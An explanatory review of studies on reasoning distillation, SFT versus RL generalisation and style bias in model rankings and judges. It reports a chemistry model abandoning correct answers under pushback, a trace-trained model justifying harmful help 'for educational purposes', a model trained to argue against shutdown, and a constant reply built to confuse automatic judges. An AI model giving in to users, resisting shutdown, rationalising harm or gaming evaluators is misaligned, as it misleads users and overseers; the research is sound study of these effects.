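Li and colleagues' student model lengthened its responses more on the hardest of four mathematics benchmarks than on the easiest, rather than by a fixed multiple. On the easiest, its average response grew from 684 tokens to 3,972, about six times as long. On the hardest, it grew from 825 to 15,902, about 19 times as long. Some of that increase may come from failed attempts that ran on, so it doesn't prove that the extra reasoning was useful.

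The studies may differ because the models were more familiar with some problems than with others. In the maze experiments, a model trained on one type of maze wrote longer traces for harder mazes of that type. The rank correlation between the length of its trace and the length of the real search was 0.98 on that type and 0.02 on another. A student model may likewise adjust the length of its reasoning well on competition mathematics, which its training traces cover, and poorly on everyday judgements.

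Hu and colleagues attribute the teacher's higher correlation to RL and the students' lower correlation to SFT on traces. Comparing each student with its earlier version provides reasonable evidence that distillation lowered the correlation. But the study can't show that RL would have avoided the problem, because the teacher is far larger than any of the students and the study includes no model of the students' size trained with RL.

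### A chemistry model under pushback

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The models write molecules in SMILES, a notation that describes their structure as a line of letters and symbols. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the recorded product exactly.

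In the distillation stage, the teacher model, Kimi K3, wrote explanations of 40,000 reactions, and the student, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, trained on each explanation followed by the reaction's product. The student then trained on its own correct answers, and finally on pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers, a form of preference training in which a checker picks the better answer. Its accuracy on 5,000 new reactions was 1.2% at the start, 31.0% after distillation, 38.9% after training on its correct answers and 42.8% after training on the pairs.

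Distillation improved more than the format of the answers. When Aneesh and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, 89% of the answers the untrained model finished were in the right format, but its accuracy stayed between 1% and 2%. Format does affect the last part of the gain. The student sometimes answered without closing its reasoning section, and under a stricter rule that ignores such answers, the last stage raised accuracy only from 34.5% to 34.9%.

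Distillation also made the model backtrack less in its written reasoning. Before training, every trace contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". After distillation, 13% did, close to the 11% in the teacher's traces. The teacher, Kimi K3, could see the recorded product while it wrote, and the prompt asked for a concise explanation under fixed headings, so it had little need to backtrack. A student can learn from such traces how to explain a product, but they contain few examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it. One trace gives the correct product but names the wrong nitrogen atom as the one that reacts.

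Less backtracking does not necessarily make a model worse, since the untrained model backtracked constantly and almost never got the right answer. Telling the distilled student to consider alternatives more than doubled its backtracking phrases but did not clearly change its accuracy. Telling it to think more increased its average output from 488 to 651 tokens and lowered its accuracy by 0.9 points.

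The pushback test checks whether a model keeps a correct answer when someone challenges it without giving a reason. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. Whether or not the answer is right, the researchers reply that it is incorrect and ask for the correct product. In a comparison run, they only ask the model to review its work.
3. They compare accuracy after the two replies, and count how many right answers the model abandons and how many wrong ones it corrects.

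The chat software removes old reasoning traces, so the model's input includes its earlier answer but not its written steps. The model can't recheck those steps and has to work the problem out again.

| | After distillation | After first self-training stage | After second self-training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned when told "incorrect" | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected when told "incorrect" | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
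| Accuracy lost compared with neutral review | 3.7 points | 4.1 points | 9.2 points |

Out of 1,000 reactions, the final model gets about 416 right at first. When told that it is wrong, it abandons 134 of those right answers and corrects 37 of the 584 wrong ones, which leaves 319 right. After a neutral review, about 411 are right. Starting over with the original question would have worked better than pushback, since a new attempt corrects 17.4% of wrong answers and loses only 25.1% of right ones.

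Aneesh and colleagues conclude that training made the model more sensitive to negative feedback, but the loss grew from 3.7 to 9.2 points mostly because the final model has more right answers to lose. It abandons almost the same share of them as it did after distillation. If the distilled model had started with the final model's accuracy and responded to feedback in the same way as before, it would have lost about 7.6 points. The rise from 21.5% to 32.3% in the second stage of self-training is better evidence of a change in behaviour.

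The test shows that a model can often find the right answer without being able to defend it. A model may reason well and still give in to a user, so the test does not show that the model never reasoned. The reply also tells the model to provide the correct product, so a model that changes its answer is partly following an instruction. Real users who object are also often right. Because the researchers report no pushback results from before distillation, the test can't show that copying traces made the model give in more easily. The test can be applied to any model on questions with known answers.

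How much a student learns from a trace depends heavily on what it already knows. The same traces had a much larger effect on a stronger student. Distillation alone raised Qwen3.8-27B from 26.3% to 79.0%, above its teacher's 57.4%. The two stages of self-training added less than a point, which may be chance. The smaller student never learned to predict reactions that form a new ring containing atoms other than carbon, while the larger one got 42.7% of them right after the same training.

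Some of the larger student's gain came from learning to finish its reasoning within the token limit. Before training, it did so on only 41% of questions, and 54% of those answers were right. The short, direct style that left the smaller student with few examples of revision may have helped the larger one finish.

The student's lead over its teacher, Kimi K3, is also less impressive than it looks. Around 15 of the 21.6 points come from reductions, oxidations and deprotections (the removal of a protective chemical group), where the dataset usually leaves out the chemical that drives the reaction. Without that chemical, Kimi K3 tended to predict that nothing would happen, while the student had learned what the dataset normally records. But the student also did better on several types of reaction where this chemical wasn't missing, scoring 87.7% against 82.7% on acylations, for example. Aneesh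 and colleagues ran the pushback test only on the 8-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether the larger student would keep its answers.

### Form and function

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) distinguishes the form of a reasoning trace from its function. Form is the layout, such as where the working goes and how the model marks its final answer. Function is reasoning that leads to the right answer. The paper proposes that SFT mainly teaches form and that RL then finds the function.

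To test this, they made three-line traces that had the form of reasoning but almost no content. In one example, the problem is 655 + 115, and both the working and the final answer give 26. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a base model with 1 billion parameters, on eight such examples and then trained it with RL on thousands of problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

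| Training before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Thousands of correct full traces | 60.71% |
| Eight correct three-line traces | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong three-line traces | 69.30% |

The eight wrong sums probably taught the model where to put its working and answer, since they can't have taught it arithmetic. The grader accepts an answer only in an exact format, so a model that doesn't know the format may rarely earn a reward. Once the model knows the format, RL can build on abilities from pretraining.

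The reason eight short examples did better than thousands of full ones is less clear. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on detailed solutions narrows the range of approaches the model tries during RL. But the two training sets differ in size and content, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. The advantage of wrong examples over correct ones at eight examples may well be chance, since correct three-line traces reached as much as 69.8% with other numbers of examples.

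Another result in the paper contradicts the idea that SFT teaches only form. Misra and colleagues inserted realistic errors into full GSM8K solutions, such as a wrong operation or a missing step, and usually carried each error through to the end. Without any RL, the model scored 43.6% after training on correct solutions, but an average of 13.8% when every training example contained an error. The layout was the same in both cases, so the lower score shows that the model learned from the content of the examples.

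RL then brought the scores back to around 60%, however bad the SFT data had been. In the worst case, SFT had left the model with almost no correct answers, and RL still brought it within two points of the model first trained on correct solutions. A low score after SFT therefore doesn't mean the model has lost the ability to learn the task. Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between scores before and after RL, partly because RL brought nearly all the models trained on full solutions to about the same score, which left little variation to explain.

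These findings come from one small model and one benchmark, and the advantage of the three-line traces shrinks with more attempts. The model trained with RL and no SFT solved 80.1% of problems when given 32 attempts at each, and no form of prior training added as much as ten points, so much of the benefit was in reaching the right answer in fewer attempts. Larger models may need less help with format. RL can recover from bad examples only where a checker can recognise a correct answer.

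The kind of error also mattered. For the model trained by SFT alone, faulty working followed by the right answer did the least damage and correct working followed by a wrong answer did the most, perhaps because the latter taught the model to write answers that did not follow from its steps.

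## When supervised fine-tuning does build transferable skill

A model that has learned only to imitate solutions should not improve on subjects missing from its training examples. In 2025, two influential studies found that SFT mostly produced such models, while RL produced gains on new tasks too. Other researchers have since got large gains on new tasks from ordinary SFT by changing the examples or training for longer, using the same loss and sometimes the same base model.

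### The case that SFT memorizes

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model has to write an equation that uses four card values to make 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through city streets. The prompt states the rules, and the researchers changed one rule in each task for the test. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

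| Score under the changed rule | Starting point | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation steps, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation steps, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

SFT made the model worse at every changed task. But 1.3% is too low to reflect only a lack of skill, since a model picking at random from the few permitted moves would do much better. The SFT model was probably still answering with compass directions. Chu and colleagues also started RL from a model that had already gone through some SFT, which they found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers, so the results don't show that RL can do without SFT.

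Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used more realistic tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. For SFT, they used solutions written by a larger model, keeping those with correct final answers. For RL, they used only the known answers.

| Average over four tests | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
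| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper reports 60.0% for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0%.) SFT improved the average on other reasoning, but nearly all of the gain came from one planning test. The main evidence against SFT is in the last row.

Part of that loss is probably due to the format of the model's answers. In HaluEval, one of the four tests, the model must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a text contains invented information. The SFT model scored 2.3%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also used SFT to train this base model on mathematics, and their model scored 72.8% on HaluEval. The fall from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions,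 is harder to dismiss because Ren and colleagues saw a similar fall early in training.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models by a transferability index:

`TI = 100 · (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)`

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the base model's score. RL-trained models had consistently higher values than SFT models, which often had negative ones on tasks that need little reasoning. The index is sensitive to low starting scores, though. The planning test score rose from 10.7% to 68.6% after SFT, a relative gain of 541%, and some of that improvement may come from learning how to present an answer.

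They suggest that SFT does more damage because it changes a model more. SFT did change next-token probabilities much more than RL did. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, their measure of change in the model's internal states was 38.2 for SFT and 36.9 for RL. A difference that small can't explain why one model lost 25 points and the other gained eight.

### What a fixed prompt teaches

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) investigated why models trained with SFT fail when the rules change. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to play Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts renamed the commands, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. Success with the renamed commands rose briefly during training and then usually fell to nearly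 zero.

The researchers built a fake version of the test to find out whether the models had failed to learn the puzzle or were ignoring the new names. They prompted the models to answer with numbers but scored only the original words as correct. In Sokoban, models did about as well on the fake version as on the original task, so they could solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instruction to use numbers.

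This is because, when the jack is worth 10 in every training example, a model that always treats it as 10 gets the same SFT loss as one that reads the rule giving its value. Training therefore does nothing to make the model use that rule.

Lin and colleagues removed this shortcut by varying the rules. In Sokoban, each training example used four random words as the commands and explained them in the prompt. In the card game, the face cards took several values. The models then did much better with rules they had never seen and kept nearly all of their skill at the original task. They also failed the fake version, as they should if they were following the prompt.

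Models trained on answers alone also did much worse on harder puzzles, which had a larger grid, a second box or a fifth card. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples improved these scores considerably. With both worked reasoning and varied prompts, SFT matched or beat RL on both games. But the worked reasoning came from a model that the researchers had first trained with RL on each game. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a skill that generalises, at least in two puzzles with checkable answers, but not that SFT could have discovered the skill without RL.

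### Training on mathematics and testing on science and code

Ren and colleagues trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long reasoning trace and solution by Qwen3-32B. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and went through the set eight times. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. An appendix puts the starting science score at 41.8%, which would make that gain slightly larger. Learning the answer format probably explains little of the improvement, since the base model was already well above chance on the science questions and a program has to pass tests to count as correct.

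The scores did not rise steadily. These are averages over three training runs:

| Training steps | Science | Programming | Following instructions | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 29.3% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 46.1% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 63.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

After 20 training steps, the model had learned to write very long answers but not to make use of the length. Many answers probably hit the limit of 32,768 tokens before reaching a conclusion. In one geometry problem, the model at step 40 repeatedly wrote that it was stuck with an unmanageable equation, but it never switched to a simpler approach and ran out of tokens. By step 640, it solved the same problem in two ways, found that the results disagreed, and traced the error to a particular step. The model learned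 the style first and gained the competence with further training on the same examples.

After one epoch of training, scores had risen modestly in science and fallen in following instructions. Ren and colleagues think that short training explains much of the weak transfer in the earlier study of mathematics. When they trained their own model for one epoch at a lower learning rate, its scores fell to 34.4% in programming and 40.5% in following instructions.

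The dip and recovery also appeared with a different teacher, with programming examples, and in other model families. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B fell from 36.3% to 1.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and finished at 54.7%. Instruction following didn't always recover. Granite's instruction-following score finished at 42.3%, down from 55.2%.

Ren and colleagues then changed the training data for Qwen3-14B-Base. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

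| Training data | MATH500 | Science | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, traces and solutions | 95.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Same problems, solutions only | 82.4% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown game, traces and solutions | 91.5% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

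Countdown is a toy game in which the player combines a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Traces of solving it contain a lot of trial, checking and backtracking but almost no mathematical knowledge. Training on them still improved the model's mathematics more than training on solutions to real mathematics problems did. The traces can't have taught the model much mathematics, so they must have helped it use what it had learned in pretraining, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

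The human solutions were often short and skipped steps. Training on them nearly halved the programming score, although the problems were the same. Poor examples like these could lead a researcher to blame SFT for a fault in the data.

The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, never got past the verbose stage. Its MATH500 score fell from 58.9% to 56.2% and its science score from 14.3% to 9.4%. At the end of training, it still wrote about 28,000 tokens per science answer, three times as many as the 14B model. In one problem, it found the right candidates early and then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. But its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, so Ren and colleagues are too harsh when they describe its gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks.

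They also measured how well the two models predicted the teacher's traces. The words on which the 14B model had the largest advantages included "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction. The small model could write these words, but it was worse at predicting where the teacher would use them.

Training on traces also made the 14B model less safe. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers.

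| Training | Fully harmful answers | Answers with self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Traces and solutions | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The trained model often began with a warning, then wrote a justification such as "for educational purposes" and helped anyway. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to look for ways around obstacles and treated a refusal as another obstacle. This is plausible but unproven. They counted justifications by searching for set phrases, and training on solutions alone made these phrases far more common with little increase in harmful answers. The test also started from a base model with no safety training, so it doesn't show how much of a finished assistant's safety training would survive.

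Ren and colleagues compared SFT with RL using the same base model, questions and number of updates. SFT scored 66.0% on AIME 2024, and the better of two RL runs scored 19.7%. That RL result looks unusually weak, since Huan and colleagues got 55.7% with RL from the same base model, although on different problems. Ren and colleagues caution against a general ranking of the two methods, because the total computation differed and RL depends heavily on how the developer sets the reward.

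### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL usually gets more data than SFT in these comparisons, because the model makes several attempts at every question. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per question in RL, and tested it on twelve reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics. They then increased the SFT data in steps:

1. One correct attempt per question, where they could obtain one, gave about 15,000 examples.
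2. As many correct attempts per question as RL had produced gave about 39,000.
3. Adding about 98,000 wrong attempts gave about 138,000, the same number of attempts as in RL.

The attempts came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the Qwen2.5-7B model already trained with RL. The base model averaged 33.8% on the twelve benchmarks and the RL-trained model 43.8%.

| Source of the SFT examples | 15,000 examples | 138,000 examples |
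|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7% | 43.7% |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1% | 44.4% |

The middle step, with 39,000 correct attempts, already brought SFT close to RL. Adding the wrong attempts helped further, probably because much of their reasoning was sound. Two language models judged the intermediate steps entirely or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of a sample of these attempts. Replacing about 10,000 wrong attempts with new correct ones gave about the same average, 43.4%.

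Training on more attempts per question also exposes the model to more ways to solve a problem. Another language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as parity arguments and generating functions. One attempt per question from the RL-trained model covered 101 of these methods, and eight attempts per question covered 132. When Hou and colleagues removed rare methods from the training data, the resulting model used such methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 when the data included them.

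They also proved a related result for a much simplified one-layer model in which each question has K correct answers, each reached by a different method. After SFT, the model generalises to methods that make up at least 1/log K of a question's examples (roughly 22% for K = 100). For methods that make up no more than 1/K (1% for K = 100), it gives the right answer at most half the time. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so the model learns all K methods about equally well. The proof assumes that pretraining has already linked each method to its answer, so it describes how a model learns to use knowledge it already has.

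RL also in effect selects its training questions, because a model learns nothing from a question it fails on every attempt. Hou and colleagues found that SFT on about 10,000 questions that the model had solved during RL gave better general reasoning than SFT on the full 15,000. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, also attributes part of RL's advantage to data selection and proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap.

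The evidence that SFT can beat RL is weak, and it is safer to treat the two as tied. The best mixture led RL by 0.6 points, about the size of the statistical error in that difference, and the researchers did not measure how much results vary between training runs. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6% and RL 42.5%.

The SFT models that tied with RL learned mostly from a model already trained with RL. SFT on the full set of attempts from Qwen3-14B alone reached only 36.7%. So the experiment supports the view that SFT can transfer a general skill, but it gives little reason to think a developer could have skipped RL.

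Answer format may also explain some of the differences. Guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would score 10%, yet some SFT models scored about 1%. The base model scored 9.2%, but Ren and colleagues got 34.8% from it with a different prompt. The table covers models trained on about 15,000 examples and separates MMLU-Pro and a variant of it from the other ten benchmarks.

| | RL | SFT, best mixture | SFT, RL-trained model's attempts | SFT, Qwen3-14B's attempts |
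|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve benchmarks | 43.8% | 40.1% | 38.7% | 34.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.7% | 21.3% | 19.4% | 1.1% |
| MMLU-Pro+ | 31.8% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 0.8% |
| Average of the other ten | 44.7% | 44.5% | 43.2% | 41.7% |

Without those two tests, RL's lead over the best mixture shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2. The SFT models may have been worse at answering these exam questions, but scores of 1% suggest that the grader often could not find a readable answer. This weakens both sides of the debate, because RL may have had little advantage in reasoning to begin with, and the larger SFT datasets may have closed the gap partly by fixing the answer format.

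### The conditions for transfer

Whether SFT teaches a skill that carries over to new tasks seems to depend on the strength of the base model, the quality and variety of the examples, how similar they are to the model's own writing, and the length of training. Ren and colleagues varied several of these factors but did not test every combination, so their relative importance is unknown.

A strong base model matters, but parameter count is only a rough guide to strength. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B, but it started with lower mathematics scores, and training on the Countdown traces raised its MATH500 score by less than a point. In the chemistry experiment, the stronger student also gained far more from the same traces.

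The examples also need to be correct enough to learn from and varied enough to rule out shortcuts. A checker can verify final answers, but the steps leading to them matter too, as the human solutions that did so much harm show. The examples need to vary in whatever will change in use, including the instructions and solution methods. Narrow data can be enough for a narrow task, as targeted imitation of ChatGPT was for short factual questions.

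Fine-tuning on examples close to a model's own writing seems to do less damage to its existing knowledge. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to express concern for animal welfare, and separately to argue against being shut down. Either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model itself rewrote the training answers to make the reasons explicit. The model kept more of its accuracy on GPQA when trained on its own rewrites than on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Anthropic's Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, but those by a larger Qwen model did not, so how closely the text resembles the model's own writing seems to matter more than how capable the rewriting model is.

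However, GPT-4.1's versions taught the intended behaviour more strongly. The experiment also measured the loss of old skills, not the growth of new ones, for which closeness may matter less. Ren and colleagues got similar gains when DeepSeek-R1, a model from another developer, wrote the traces.

Studies disagree on whether a longer training run should repeat a small dataset or pass once through a larger one. With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, Ren and colleagues got 59.9% on the science questions from 2,500 examples seen eight times, but only 46.8% from 20,000 examples seen once. Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller dataset gave worse general reasoning than one pass through a larger one with about the same computation. The results may differ because the long traces in the first study were harder to learn in a single pass. Training can also be too aggressive.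 When Ren and colleagues doubled both the learning rate and the number of epochs, and didn't lower the rate during training, scores fell on most benchmarks, including mathematics, and the answers began to grow longer again.

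## Why preference ratings reward style, and how to correct for it

A model can also become superficial without copying anyone's answers. Preference training teaches it to produce whatever raters prefer, and raters respond to length, formatting and tone as well as correctness. Similar ratings determine a model's place on public leaderboards, so developers have a commercial reason to please raters. Statistical corrections can remove some of style's effect on a ranking, but they can't be used to tell which answers are right.

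### Ranking models by paired comparison

Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a UC Berkeley research project, shows users two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. In the paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported more than 240,000 votes after the site's first months. The site is now a company, Arena, which counted more than 82 million votes in 2026.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into a ranking. It gives each language model a strength, s, and predicts that A beats B with probability

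`P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))`

A program then finds the strengths that best predict the votes. Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and if one is stronger by 0.41, it wins 60% of the time. The strengths reflect everything that sways voters, including style.

Style control adds terms for visible features of the two answers:

`P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β · (difference in length, lists, headings))`

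The program uses the same votes to estimate a coefficient in β for each feature. A positive coefficient means voters tend to favour the answer with more of that feature.

As an example, suppose that A beats B in 60% of 600 comparisons, and that A usually writes the longer answer.

| | Comparisons | Wins for A | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 480 | 320 | 67% |
| A's answer is shorter | 120 | 40 | 33% |
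| All | 600 | 360 | 60% |

Count the difference in length as +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. A win rate of two-thirds corresponds to 0.69 inside σ, and a win rate of one-third to −0.69. The two rows therefore give

`s_A − s_B + β = 0.69`
`s_A − s_B − β = −0.69`

The solution is s_A − s_B = 0 and β = 0.69. At equal length, A's predicted win rate is 50%, so its whole lead came from writing longer answers more often.

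That conclusion depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the votes. A might write longer answers on subjects it handles well and shorter ones on subjects it handles badly. The table would look the same, but the correction would take away credit A deserved for better answers.

### What the corrections did to the rankings

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied style control to the site's votes. Two small models fell in the overall ranking, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Models with scores too close to separate share a rank, so a modest change in score can move a model several places.

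Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one unit longer on LMSYS's normalised length scale would win about 56% of otherwise even matches. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

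AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard, uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge instead of human voters. The judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily exploit the judge's preference for longer answers. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its answers beat its ordinary ones 64.3% of the time, compared with 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

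Their correction predicts the judge's choice from three things: which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and the difference in length. The length term is

`φ · tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the difference)`

Tanh levels off, so extra length counts for less once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. After estimating φ, the method sets this term to zero and averages the predicted win rates over all the instructions to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

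With the correction, the detailed version of GPT-4 Turbo won 51.6% and the concise version 41.9%. The gap may remain because the correction is incomplete, or because the concise answers left out something useful. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models that had gone through preference training fell the most, perhaps because their developers had tried to make them score well on AlpacaEval.

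The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The closer agreement suggests that the judge's ratings rewarded length even more than people's did. It doesn't prove that the corrected ranking measures correctness better, because Chatbot Arena didn't yet correct for style.

The problem persists with newer models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from comparisons users made during their own conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Style control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat first. Education evidently doesn't prevent this bias, since 89% of the users had a college degree. But most of their questions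 were everyday ones, so few were judging answers as experts in the subject.

Arena still offers a style-controlled text ranking. In *Text style control is out of sync*, for example, its staff add a missing 2026 model to the published data. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records how the company has adjusted its methods:

- In August 2025, it returned the ranking for web search to the plain Bradley–Terry model, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.
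- In November 2025, it added a ranking based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. This selects expert-level questions, which doesn't guarantee expert voters.
- In May 2026, it corrected for two more biases in votes collected during ongoing conversations. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage.
- In June 2026, it launched a ranking of AI agents that uses signals such as file downloads and retries as well as votes.

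Some of the agent signals measure competence more directly than votes do. One, revised in October 2026, measures how often an agent's commands fail, and a language model classifies whether each failure was the agent's fault. Whether the agent was at fault is a much narrower question than which of two answers is better. A file download is weaker evidence, because a user may download a file without checking it.

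### How people and model judges weigh errors

The leaderboards show that style affects votes, but they don't show how much voters care about mistakes. Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance* by putting flaws into machine-written answers and having crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. This helps explain why crowd workers rated the 2023 imitation models close to ChatGPT.

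Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined model judges in more detail. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, another automatic leaderboard, and asked the judge to score five separate qualities as well as give an overall preference. Averaged over four judges, the correlations with the overall score were:

| Quality | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
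| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These figures don't prove that the judges decided by style. A judge may form an overall opinion first and then give style a matching score. Correctness also has a high correlation, as it would if the better models were better at most things.

A second experiment provides stronger evidence because it changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues made a separate altered copy of one model's answers for each kind of flaw. To add factual errors, they changed one important fact in every answer by hand. For the other flaws, they had a language model rewrite the answers and told it to keep all the facts.

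| Change to the answers | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A sarcastic answer with the right facts did far worse than a polite one with a serious error. The comparison isn't quite even, since sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected only one point. A judge might also miss an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge, not because it prefers a certain style, but the effect is the same for a developer who relies on the score. Feuer and colleagues tested one leaderboard and used a small 2024 model as the judge in this experiment, so the percentages may not apply to current judges.

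Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "model" that gave the same reply to every instruction. It won 86.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons after controlling for response length, compared with 57.5% for the best genuine model with a verified score at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about level with the best model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

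This is weaker evidence of a preference for style than it may seem, because the winning reply contained text designed to confuse the judge about which answers it was comparing. Zheng and colleagues also tried constant replies that consisted only of praise for their own accuracy and clarity, and these won less than 1% of the time. So the judge could recognise an answer with no relevant content, even when it was confidently worded. The attack shows that a judge can have security flaws that correcting for length doesn't fix. The correction actually raised the winning reply's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the reply was short.

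### From biased ratings to biased training

Preference training usually starts with the same formula as the leaderboards. Developers train the reward model, r, on pairs of answers by minimising

`loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))`

If raters choose the longer of two equally correct answers two-thirds of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.69 higher, as in the worked example. The language model then learns to write longer answers. SFT moves a model only as far as the style of its examples, but preference training has no example to match, so a model can keep gaining reward by exaggerating a feature such as length until the penalty for drifting from its starting point outweighs the gain.

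Feuer and colleagues measured how one form of preference training affected three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each already tuned on a different SFT dataset. They compared the judge's scores with results on benchmarks with known answers.

| SFT dataset | Judge's score, before and after | World knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5% → 24.5% |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6% → 21.8% |
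| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2% → 21.4% |

The judge's scores rose by between half and nearly threefold, while knowledge fell slightly each time. Preference training did improve the Magpie model's safety by five points and its instruction following by about two, although the second change is within the margin of error. But a developer who looked only at the judge's score would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

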